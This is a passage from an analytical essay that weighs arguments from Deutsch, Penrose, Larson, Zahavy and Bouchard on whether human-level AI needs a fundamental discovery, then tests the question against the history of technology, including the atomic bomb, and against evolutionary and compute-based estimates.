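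Deutsch thinks the program would have to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks only people do this, by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. His later essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) gives the example of early humans learning to make fire. Someone who watches an expert cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what the groove and the kindling are for. Deutsch argues that statistical learning can't supply the guess. Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, can adjust existing hypotheses or choose among them but can't add a new one.

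One reply is that the list of hypotheses can be as long as one likes. Hutter's AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis, so it never has to add a new one, but searching the list would take an impossible amount of computation. In the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks*, a commenter on the *Aeon* essay argued similarly that creativity must be some form of search, which past experience makes more efficient. An LLM fits that description fairly well. It can compose hypotheses that nobody has written down, and its training on past reasoning makes it more likely to produce sensible ones.

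Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but says it has no fixed objective. A chess program looks only for checkmate, whereas people revise their aims and may even decide in the middle of a game to play for an interesting position instead of a win. He concludes that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how they train every LLM. But a training objective doesn't have to become the trained system's only aim. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction alone, yet some people take vows of celibacy or spend their lives on number theory.

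Deutsch also treats the ability to explain as all or nothing. Dwarkesh Patel challenged him on this on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel cited a survey that put 21 to 24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. If explanatory ability comes in degrees, machines could acquire it gradually, and their partial successes would count as progress.

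The third step is that nobody knows how people create explanations. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, states that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On this view, nothing AI systems have achieved since 2012 counts against his position, but that also makes the position hard to test. The LessWrong essay *Reasoning was not made for deduction* agrees that we lack a satisfactory explanation of mind, but concludes that people have already created artificial minds without one. Deutsch wouldn't call an LLM a mind, but he does consider whether programs as capable as apes could evolve into AGI in a virtual world. He objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering, but doesn't say that it would fail.

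Finally, he argues that the problem of developing AGI is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". He also thinks the answer can't be very complicated. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. From this he infers that "it is plausible that just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", although the idea would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

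People who cite the essay to argue that AGI needs a great discovery often omit that he thought the discovery might be near. But his inference from the small genetic difference between humans and other apes is weak. That difference is a small share of the genome, but it still amounts to tens of millions of DNA letters. Most of them probably have nothing to do with thinking, and the rest could encode one idea or thousands. They also modify an ape brain that could already see, move, remember and learn, and AI engineers don't have such a brain to start from.

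Deutsch has since accepted a test of general intelligence that a machine could pass. In a public conversation on September 24, 2025 (date from SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of uniting gravity and quantum mechanics in one theory. The model would still look like a language model, but it could explain how it had solved the problem and why it had chosen it. Windows Central reported that Deutsch agreed this would settle the matter. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his reason, which was that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

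If a larger version of today's models passed this test, no breakthrough in philosophy would have been necessary, so Deutsch has said what would prove him wrong. Failure would show much less, because almost no human could pass either. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that physicists, with help from one of its models, had reached a result about gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. They found that certain graviton interactions, which a standard argument rules out, do occur when the particles' momenta line up in a special way. OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons* calls this a small step towards reconciling the two theories, which seems fair. To pass Altman's test, a machine would have to produce the whole theory and pick the problem itself.

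### Penrose on mathematical insight

Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that people may need a new theory of quantum gravity before they can build a mind. His argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems. A formal system $F$ is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof in it. $F$ is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement $G$ about whole numbers that is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of it:

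$$G \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Provable}_F(G)$$

Suppose $F$ proves $G$. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, which $F$ can reproduce, so $F$ would also prove that a proof of $G$ exists. That is the negation of $G$, so $F$ would be inconsistent. A consistent $F$ therefore never proves $G$, which is what $G$ states, so $G$ is true.

Penrose applies this to mathematicians. If their ability to see mathematical truth came from a program in their heads, some formal system $F$ would prove exactly what they can establish. But mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true, even though $F$ can't prove it. From this contradiction, Penrose concludes that mathematical insight does not come from any program. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961.

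Most logicians think the mistake lies in the claim that mathematicians can see that $G$ is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional statement as well. To conclude that $G$ is true, mathematicians would have to know that $F$ is consistent. Almost everyone is confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but the $F$ in Penrose's argument has to capture everything mathematicians could ever establish, and nobody has seen such a system, let alone checked it. Very able people have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms meant to ground arithmetic in logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

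Penrose answers that mathematicians correct such errors, and that he means only the conclusions they regard as unassailable after reflection. But Frege's axioms had seemed close to unassailable too. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers showed that, under natural assumptions, the belief that one knows one's own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Turing had said in 1947 that these theorems limit only machines that never make mistakes. LLMs and mathematicians both make many mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a fallible reasoner from arriving at $G$.

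Penrose argues that if insight is not computable, the brain must contain some process that no computer can simulate. Known physical laws don't seem to include such a process, so he places it in a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have. With the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in the brain would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect nerve cells, which work in thousandths of a second. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the assumptions behind that figure. Deutsch wrote in the 2012 essay that neither he nor most researchers in the quantum theory of computation found such proposals plausible.

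Penrose's argument is the only version of the claim that requires new laws of physics, as Newton's breakthrough did. If Penrose were right, no amount of scaling on ordinary computers would be enough, although a machine that exploited the new physics might succeed. AI systems running on ordinary computers have now proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This doesn't strictly refute Penrose, who could say that the systems find proofs without understanding them, but it leaves little for his non-computable ingredient to explain.

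### Zahavy and Larson on inventing hypotheses

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) held that people use three kinds of inference, and that only one, which he called abduction, introduces new ideas. Abduction means inventing a hypothesis that would explain an observation.

| Inference | What one starts from | What one concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white (rule), and these beans are from this bag (case) | These beans are white (result) |
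| Induction | These beans are from this bag (case), and they are white (result) | All the beans in this bag are white (rule) |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white (rule), and these beans are white (result) | These beans are from this bag (case) |

Only the deduction is certain. The beans in the last row might have come from somewhere else.

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that human-level AI was not imminent because computers could not perform abduction, which means guessing at an explanation for what one observes. People do this constantly, he wrote, even to follow a conversation, because they have to guess what a speaker means. Computers could deduce and generalize, but Larson held that no combination of the two yields abduction and that nobody had a workable theory of how to program it. He concluded that AI needed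 a fundamental breakthrough. His everyday examples now count against him, because LLMs follow conversations very well even though nobody gave them a theory of abduction.

Part of the difficulty is that Peirce used "abduction" both for forming a hypothesis and for choosing one, as Salimi, Adim and colleagues (2026) note in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research on abduction in LLMs. If these are separate steps, inventing a hypothesis may consist of one process that proposes many candidates and another that tests and discards them. Computers can do both. But how a good scientist reaches a promising candidate after a few tries instead of a few billion remains unexplained.

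Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) think LLMs only appear to perform abduction, because they draw on texts that already contain people's explanations. LLMs' proposals certainly do come from such texts, but depending on earlier explanations can't by itself disqualify a new one. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both took a central idea from Malthus's writing.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to show that search and judgment are not enough. He asks whether an LLM with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The title comes from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. The mind jumps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from the axioms, and checks them against experience. Zahavy thinks current systems could manage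 the deductions but not the jump.

Zahavy first rules out induction, arguing that Einstein had almost no data to generalize from. Newton's theory fitted observation extremely well. It requires a body's resistance to acceleration to match the pull of gravity on it, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan to its model of the solar system instead of rethinking space and time.

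Even with plentiful data, an AI system may not arrive at the right theory. The economist and computer scientist Keyon Vafa and his colleagues found that models trained to predict a system's behavior often fail to recover the laws behind it. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "there seems to be a long way to go" even for basic mechanics.

But a contradiction, as well as a prediction error, can be a sign that a theory is wrong. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2018) shows that Einstein started from a contradiction. In 1907 he tried to fit gravity into special relativity in the most obvious way. In the resulting theory, how fast a body fell depended on its sideways speed, which conflicted with the fact, known since Galileo, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. The evidence was old and scarce, but Einstein could clearly see from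 it that something had to change. Zahavy concedes that an AI could find such contradictions in the scientific literature but doubts that it could find the axioms that resolve them.

Zahavy's second step is that the axioms can't come from deduction, since deduction needs axioms to start from. That is true of any complete set of axioms, but old premises can still lead a long way toward a new theory. Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction, from special relativity and the quantum theory of fields. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that Zheng-Xin raised this case in a public reply to Zahavy. The comparison is not very fair, because Feynman knew which equations he was looking for and used a theory that did not exist in 1907.

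The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström is a better example. He tried to reconcile gravity with special relativity while changing as little as possible, and he too ended up with curved spacetime. Norton (1992) adds in *Einstein, Nordström and the early demise of scalar, Lorentz-covariant theories of gravitation* that Einstein kept pressing Nordström to face the consequences of his theory. So nobody can say how long physicists would have taken to reach curved spacetime without Einstein.

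Third, Zahavy argues that the jump came from imagined bodily experience. Einstein imagined that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. In the more famous version, a physicist stands in a closed box accelerating through empty space, and released objects seem to fall to the floor just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein could do this because he knew what both feel like, and that an LLM, by contrast, only manipulates words about them.

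The equivalence principle contributed less to general relativity than this suggests. Norton found that Einstein weakened it in 1912, when it clashed with the conservation of momentum, and that it failed altogether in the draft theory he published with Marcel Grossmann in 1913. Conservation of energy and momentum did more to determine the equations. The image of the falling man gave Einstein a direction, and he then spent eight years testing equations against requirements the theory had to meet. Zahavy himself compares the later part of that work to a search that current AI could carry out.

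Other critics cite discoveries that did not depend on bodily imagination. Balani and Panda choose Max Planck's 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. They say he made it because classical physics implied that a hot body would radiate infinite energy. Historians of physics generally reject that account, because Planck was trying to justify a formula that fitted new measurements, and the infinite energy became a famous problem only later. His proposal is still an example of abduction that did not rely on bodily imagination, but he was working from data.

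Balani and Panda also argue that LLMs lack something more fundamental than a body, because they use no more energy when they are wrong than when they are right. They cite tests of a Llama model whose uncertainty about its next word hardly changed while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. The tests are evidence that older models are poorly calibrated, but they don't show that new ideas require errors to use extra energy. Balani and Panda acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a system that used extra energy when it was wrong would invent better hypotheses.

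*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes an attempt by Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to improve a theory of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. In July 2026, a user gave the model a figure about the theory and asked it to search for similar-looking images whose sources might help. The model found that astronomers draw maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by intervening matter, in the same way. It proposed that the two subjects share the same mathematics, and calculations supported this. In both, the central operation multiplies a pattern with $\ell$ cycles around the sphere by $(\ell-1)\ell(\ell+1)(\ell+2)$, apart from a constant factor.

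Farmer offers the episode only as proof that abduction without a body is possible. A person had suggested the strategy of looking for similar images, the checking took place in the same session, and nobody has yet reproduced the result independently. The discovery was also limited to a match between two known structures. Farmer does not expect the method to yield new causes or mechanisms of the kind that Newton's and Darwin's theories supplied.

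Zahavy ends by proposing that researchers build world models, simulations that obey consistent physics and let an AI act inside them. DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that respond to a user's actions, is an early example. In such a simulation, an AI could run its own version of Einstein's thought experiment by cutting an elevator's cable and observing what happens.

How much this would add depends on what LLM-based systems can already do. Zahavy says the ARC-AGI puzzles require an abductive leap, because the solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, too few for induction. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the test in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. By Zahavy's standard,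 then, these systems perform abduction.

He had already limited his claim, however. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he distinguishes choosing among known explanations, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, from inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words, and he argues that only the second is out of reach for language models. The most direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before a great discovery and see what it proposes. Some researchers have begun to try this.

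### Bouchard on the speed of learning

The last argument is about data efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, bases it on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then, by Bouchard's figure, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. For the human side, Bouchard assumes that a professional reaches that level at 35 after playing for 16 hours of every day since birth. This is a deliberate exaggeration. It comes to $35 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 23.3$ years of continuous play, and

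$$\frac{60{,}000}{23.3} \approx 2{,}570$$

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of 2,500 depends heavily on what one counts. A more realistic 10,000 hours of human practice is about 1.14 years, which raises the factor to more than 50,000. But DeepMind said that each agent in an earlier AlphaStar, the first version to beat professionals, had experienced up to 200 years of play. That is only about nine times Bouchard's 23.3 years, or 175 times the 10,000 hours. The larger figure probably adds up the experience of all the agents that trained against one another. People learn the game much faster by any of these measures.

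Evolution explains some of the gap. It prepared human brains over hundreds of millions of years, and a common reply is that a fair comparison would count this as training. But the human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. That is much less than the parameters of a large LLM take up, and it contains nothing about StarCraft. Evolution can't have stored much specific knowledge there, so it must mostly have supplied a good way of learning, which is what Bouchard thinks AI lacks.

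Bouchard's second step is that general intelligence consists of fast learning, or at least requires it. StarCraft players keep inventing new tactics. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's results leveled off because the best humans played it repeatedly and learned to beat it, while it stayed the same. Bouchard expects a program like AlphaStar to do well in a five-game match but badly in a hundred-game match spread over a month.

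The comparison with AlphaStar, a 2019 program that could do only one thing, is least helpful here. A trained LLM can pick up a new task from a few examples or a page of instructions in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this ability, and the rise in scores shows how much it has improved. A person who takes up StarCraft already knows what a map, an army and a bluff are, so the closest equivalent is a trained LLM given a new task, not a network that starts from random parameters.

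But what an LLM learns in this way disappears when the conversation ends, unless it keeps notes that it can read later. People learn continually and carry what they learn in one job to the next. Notes work well for facts and instructions but poorly for skills that take a person months of practice to acquire. This gap remains even if every figure about AlphaStar is wrong.

The third step is that more data and computing power can't make up for slow learning. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that repeating the scale-up companies have already made in the reinforcement learning of LLMs would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That estimate assumes the training method stays the same, so it is an argument only against scaling current methods. Bouchard also points out that many skills leave little record to learn from. For example, psychotherapy sessions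 and many business negotiations are private, so almost no transcripts of them exist.

AI may not need to learn efficiently in every field. AlphaStar's centuries of play took only weeks, because many copies played at once on fast computers. Developers can also train a model once and copy it as often as they like, while every person has to learn to read separately. Where a computer can simulate the task or check the answer, as in games, mathematics and much of programming, inefficient learning costs money but doesn't prevent success. It matters much more in work like psychotherapy, where experience can't be sped up and mistakes hurt people. Human-level AI has to cover that work too, so efficiency still matters, but knowledge from other fields and learning within the prompt may make up for some of the missing experience.

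Bouchard's final point was that LLMs generalize very weakly. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why their trillions of words of output did not include one correct and new idea in any scientific or technical field. That question is now outdated, because the proofs of the past year show that systems that learn slowly can do original work, at least in fields where they can check their results.

### What would be missing

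Some of these arguments conflict, so they can't simply be added together. Deutsch starts from the claim that a computer can do whatever a brain does, while Penrose concludes that it can't. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement that a great discovery is needed is weaker evidence than it seems.

Only Deutsch and Penrose argue that the missing idea is on the scale of a founding theory. Deutsch's theory would explain how minds create explanations, and Penrose's would be a new physics that includes a non-computable process. The missing idea in Larson's argument could be a founding theory of inference, but it could equally be a search procedure that reliably found good hypotheses, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

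Zahavy calls for a new method, and engineers are already building early versions of the world models he has in mind. His example, the invention of general relativity, also applies mainly to superhuman AI, since hardly anyone could have invented it.

Bouchard also argues that AI needs a method for learning quickly and retaining what it learns, but allows that new ideas within deep learning might provide one. If notes, longer prompts and cheaper training turn out to be enough, ordinary engineering could work around slow learning without anyone discovering how people learn so fast.

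## Whether building a mind requires understanding it

The third premise is that people must understand the principle behind human intelligence before they can build a machine that matches it. Engineers have often built things without understanding the principles behind them, but in some fields they could do nothing until they had that understanding. The history of technology should therefore give some idea of when understanding has to come first.

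### Before and after the theory

| Technology | Working device or practice | Theory or discovery behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal breeding | Dogs, more than 10,000 years ago; Robert Bakewell's improved sheep, from the 1760s | Darwin, 1859; Mendel, 1866 |
| Steam engine | Thomas Newcomen, 1712 | Sadi Carnot, 1824 |
| Vaccination | Edward Jenner, 1796 | Germ theory, 1860s to 1880s |
| Radio | Guglielmo Marconi, 1895 | James Clerk Maxwell, 1865 |
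| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Nuclear fission, 1938 |

In breeding, steam power and vaccination, practice came before theory. Carnot set out to explain steam engines more than a century after Newcomen's began pumping water out of mines. He found how much work an engine can get from a flow of heat, though he still pictured heat as a kind of fluid. Newcomen didn't need a theory of heat, but he did need to know that air exerts pressure, which scientists had established only in the previous century. His engine condensed steam under a piston so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down.

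Jenner knew even less. He had learned that people who caught cowpox, a mild disease, seemed not to get smallpox, and he tested this by giving a boy cowpox and later exposing him to smallpox. This worked, though nobody knew what caused either disease. But smallpox remained the only disease with a vaccine for more than 80 years. Then Louis Pasteur, working with germ theory, produced vaccines against chicken cholera, anthrax and rabies between 1879 and 1885. Jenner succeeded without a theory, but the lack of one probably kept his successors from making vaccines for other diseases.

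With radio, the theory came first. Maxwell's equations implied that electrical disturbances should travel through space as waves, Heinrich Hertz set out to produce such waves in the 1880s, and Marconi used them for a telegraph. The inventor David Hughes had already picked up radio signals from electric sparks in 1879, with a telephone receiver he carried along a London street. Without the theory, the scientists who came to see his experiment didn't recognize it as a crude radio. They told him it was ordinary induction, a known effect of nearby currents, and he dropped the subject.

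### From moonshine to the bomb

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a device that could not be built until scientists made a discovery. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that atomic energy was "moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, stated without qualification that experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. The fuller wording in Badash (1986) limits the judgment to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

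Rutherford was right within that limit. He was discussing the new accelerator at Cambridge, which fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons hit a nucleus, and the machine used far more energy than it released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares getting energy this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN.

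Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. In *England 1933*, a recollection written in 1960, he describes thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked through London and suddenly seeing how a nuclear chain reaction might work. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to September 12, the day after the speech, though the Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that the exact timing is disputed.

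Szilard's idea used the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, and after 80 doublings there would be about $10^{24}$ neutrons. Szilard didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would. He patented the idea in Britain and had the patent kept secret, but few people took him seriously.

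Szilard tried beryllium, which has four protons and five neutrons. A colleague recalls on Web of Stories that atomic weights were not accurately known at the time, and that Szilard thought the fifth neutron was hardly bound to the nucleus. The experiments failed. Meanwhile, in Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed he had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up, and physicists went on splitting uranium for four years without realizing it.

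In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded in Berlin. Barium nuclei are little more than half as heavy as uranium nuclei. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realized that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and calculated that each split released about 200 million electronvolts, some 50 million times the energy from burning a carbon atom. Szilard saw at once that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", meaning that he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent.

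By the spring of 1939, experiments had shown that each fission releases about two neutrons. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small mass of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the theory was so reliable that the Americans dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design.

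The bomb came less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech and less than seven after the discovery of fission. The discovery still needed in 1933 was small compared with Newton's or Darwin's work. Physicists already had quantum mechanics and a rough picture of the nucleus, but they lacked a fact about uranium. The story supports the idea that some machines can't be built until a discovery is made, but not that the discovery has to be a founding theory.

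### Where trial and error works

Mine owners could measure how much water an engine lifted for each bushel of coal. In the 1770s the engineer John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, changed one part at a time, and roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design. Bakewell could see which of his sheep were fattest and breed from those. In both cases trials were affordable, people could see and benefit from partial successes, and each improvement gave the next person a better place to start.

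There is no such path to a nuclear bomb. Suppose each fission leads on average to $k$ further fissions. After $n$ rounds, the number of fissions per round has changed by a factor of $k^n$. If $k$ is 0.9, after 100 rounds the reaction has shrunk to less than a thirty-thousandth of its starting size. If $k$ is 1.1, it has grown almost 14,000-fold. Below $k = 1$, a tinkerer with a lump of uranium would notice nothing useful and would have no reason to spend a fortune separating out its rare form. Fermi did make gradual progress toward the threshold, from a $k$ of about 0.87 in his first test pile in 1941 to just above 1 in Chicago, but he could do so only because he knew from theory to measure $k$.

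The airplane is an intermediate case. Ford (2019) points out that the Wright brothers studied lift, stability and how to turn in the air instead of copying flapping and feathers. Ford thinks AI's attempts to imitate human conversation were a mistake similar to copying birds, and that laws of thought apply to every reasoner just as aerodynamics applies to every wing. But the Wrights had no mathematical theory of lift when they flew in 1903. They tested about 200 small wings in a homemade wind tunnel and used the shapes that worked. They had also watched birds closely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), notes that research on bird and insect flight still influences aircraft, for example in the winglets on jet wingtips.

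AI development today looks more like steam engineering than like bomb design. The training program computes an error at every step, developers can try an idea on a small model before paying for a large one, and even small improvements make a model more useful. Error also falls in a regular way as models grow. These conditions favor trial and error over theory as long as the remaining abilities can be reached in small steps that each have a measurable effect. An ability that had no effect until every part was in place would be more like a chain reaction, and developers could miss it however many experiments they ran.

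### Brooks and the Moon

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, doubts that small steps will be enough to reach human-level AI. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), he compares AI research since 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects this technology to change the world as much as the airplane did, but he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A century of better airplanes would not get anyone there, because wings need air. Someone would first have to invent rockets, which work on different principles.

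His further point is that nobody can judge how hard a goal is before knowing what technology will reach it. He explains this with the size of the Earth. At a fixed density, a planet's surface gravity is proportional to its diameter, so if the Earth were twice as wide, chemical rockets might not be able to put people into orbit. The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, shows how quickly the difficulty grows:

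$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Here $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with fuel, $m_1$ its mass without, $\Delta v$ the change in speed it needs, and $v_e$ the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit from Earth takes roughly 9 kilometers per second, and a typical exhaust speed is 3.5 kilometers per second, which gives a mass ratio of about 13. The speed needed for orbit is proportional to the planet's diameter, so the ratio would be about 170 on a planet twice as wide and about 29,000 on one four times as wide, both of which Brooks considers. Nobody in 1820 could have done this calculation, because nobody knew the equation or what chemical fuels could do. Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about intelligence.

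He is right that this kind of ignorance makes estimates unreliable, but it doesn't support his conclusion that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time". Someone who can't tell how hard a problem is can't know that it is very hard. Rutherford judged the prospects of atomic energy by the only method he knew, and within days or weeks Szilard thought of the one that worked.

The analogy also assumes what it needs to show, that present methods can't reach human-level intelligence, just as an airplane can't reach the Moon. Brooks says that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. A commenter on the essay objected that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful things between present AI and a human mind. The commenter suggested comparing AI instead to chemistry, where chemists learned to make the molecules of living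 things one after another, although people had once thought this required a vital force. Since 2020 developers have taken the same basic kind of network from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures, which fits the commenter's comparison better. This doesn't refute Brooks, because present methods could keep improving without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

### The argument from evolution

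Natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced human intelligence in small steps. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued as early as 1976 that engineers should be able to do the same, just as birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. David Chalmers put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

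Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, identified a flaw in this argument. Intelligence might evolve fairly easily, so that most planets with life eventually produce it, or it might take such extraordinary luck that only one planet with life in $10^{1000}$ does. In both cases, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, evolution's success here may not tell us whether success was likely.

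How much the effect matters depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one should favor hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Easy evolution would produce $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with such observers, so this rule makes hard evolution almost impossible to believe, whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will dislike drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the same rule, anyone who thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must be certain that they do.

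Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, one should reason as if one were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Our own existence then gives no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Other facts about life on Earth, such as how clever other animals became, still give evidence, because our being here to observe them guarantees only that our own ancestors evolved intelligence.

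Several animal lineages evolved intelligence separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved good memories and began using tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also became clever. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's or an elephant's brain therefore can't require extraordinary luck. But nervous systems themselves may have evolved only once, and no other animal has reached human-level intelligence, so extraordinary luck could have been needed to produce the first nervous system or to get from intelligence like a crow's or an elephant's to ours.

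The other evidence is timing. Suppose human evolution needed $n$ "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing all of them by time $t$ is then proportional to $t^n$. We appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Of the planets where intelligence evolves within that period, the share on which it arrives as early as it did here would be

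$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^{n}$$

which is about a fifth when $n = 7$. Robin Hanson calculated 21%. With hundreds of hard steps, we would almost certainly have arrived at the last moment. The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step took place in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

Evolution may have needed only one lucky accident to produce intelligence. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on an internet forum, describes a model in which an easy part of intelligence evolved in the ordinary way, along with a crude substitute for a second, much more complicated part. The complicated part then appeared by luck. If this is what happened, engineers could copy everything that evolution found easily and still be missing the most important part.

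Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't refute it. The effect does even less to support the third premise. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, so understanding can't be necessary in principle, even if the Earth was very lucky. The selection effect leaves open only the possibility that blind search is so unlikely to succeed that people would need understanding in practice.

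### The cost of repeating it

Engineers could try to repeat evolution directly on a computer, so several researchers have estimated how much computation that would take. The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report from Open Philanthropy. It concerns "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same thing as human-level AI. Cotra took the time since the first neurons as about $10^{16}$ seconds. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any moment and that the average one was as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps $10^4$ arithmetic operations a second:

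$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}$$

No computer comes close to this. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, a billion billion times fewer. Shulman and Bostrom had already concluded from a similar estimate that a century of steady improvement in computer chips would not be enough. Cotra treated the figure as a cautious upper estimate and thought there was about a 10% chance that training such an AI with the methods of 2020 would take more.

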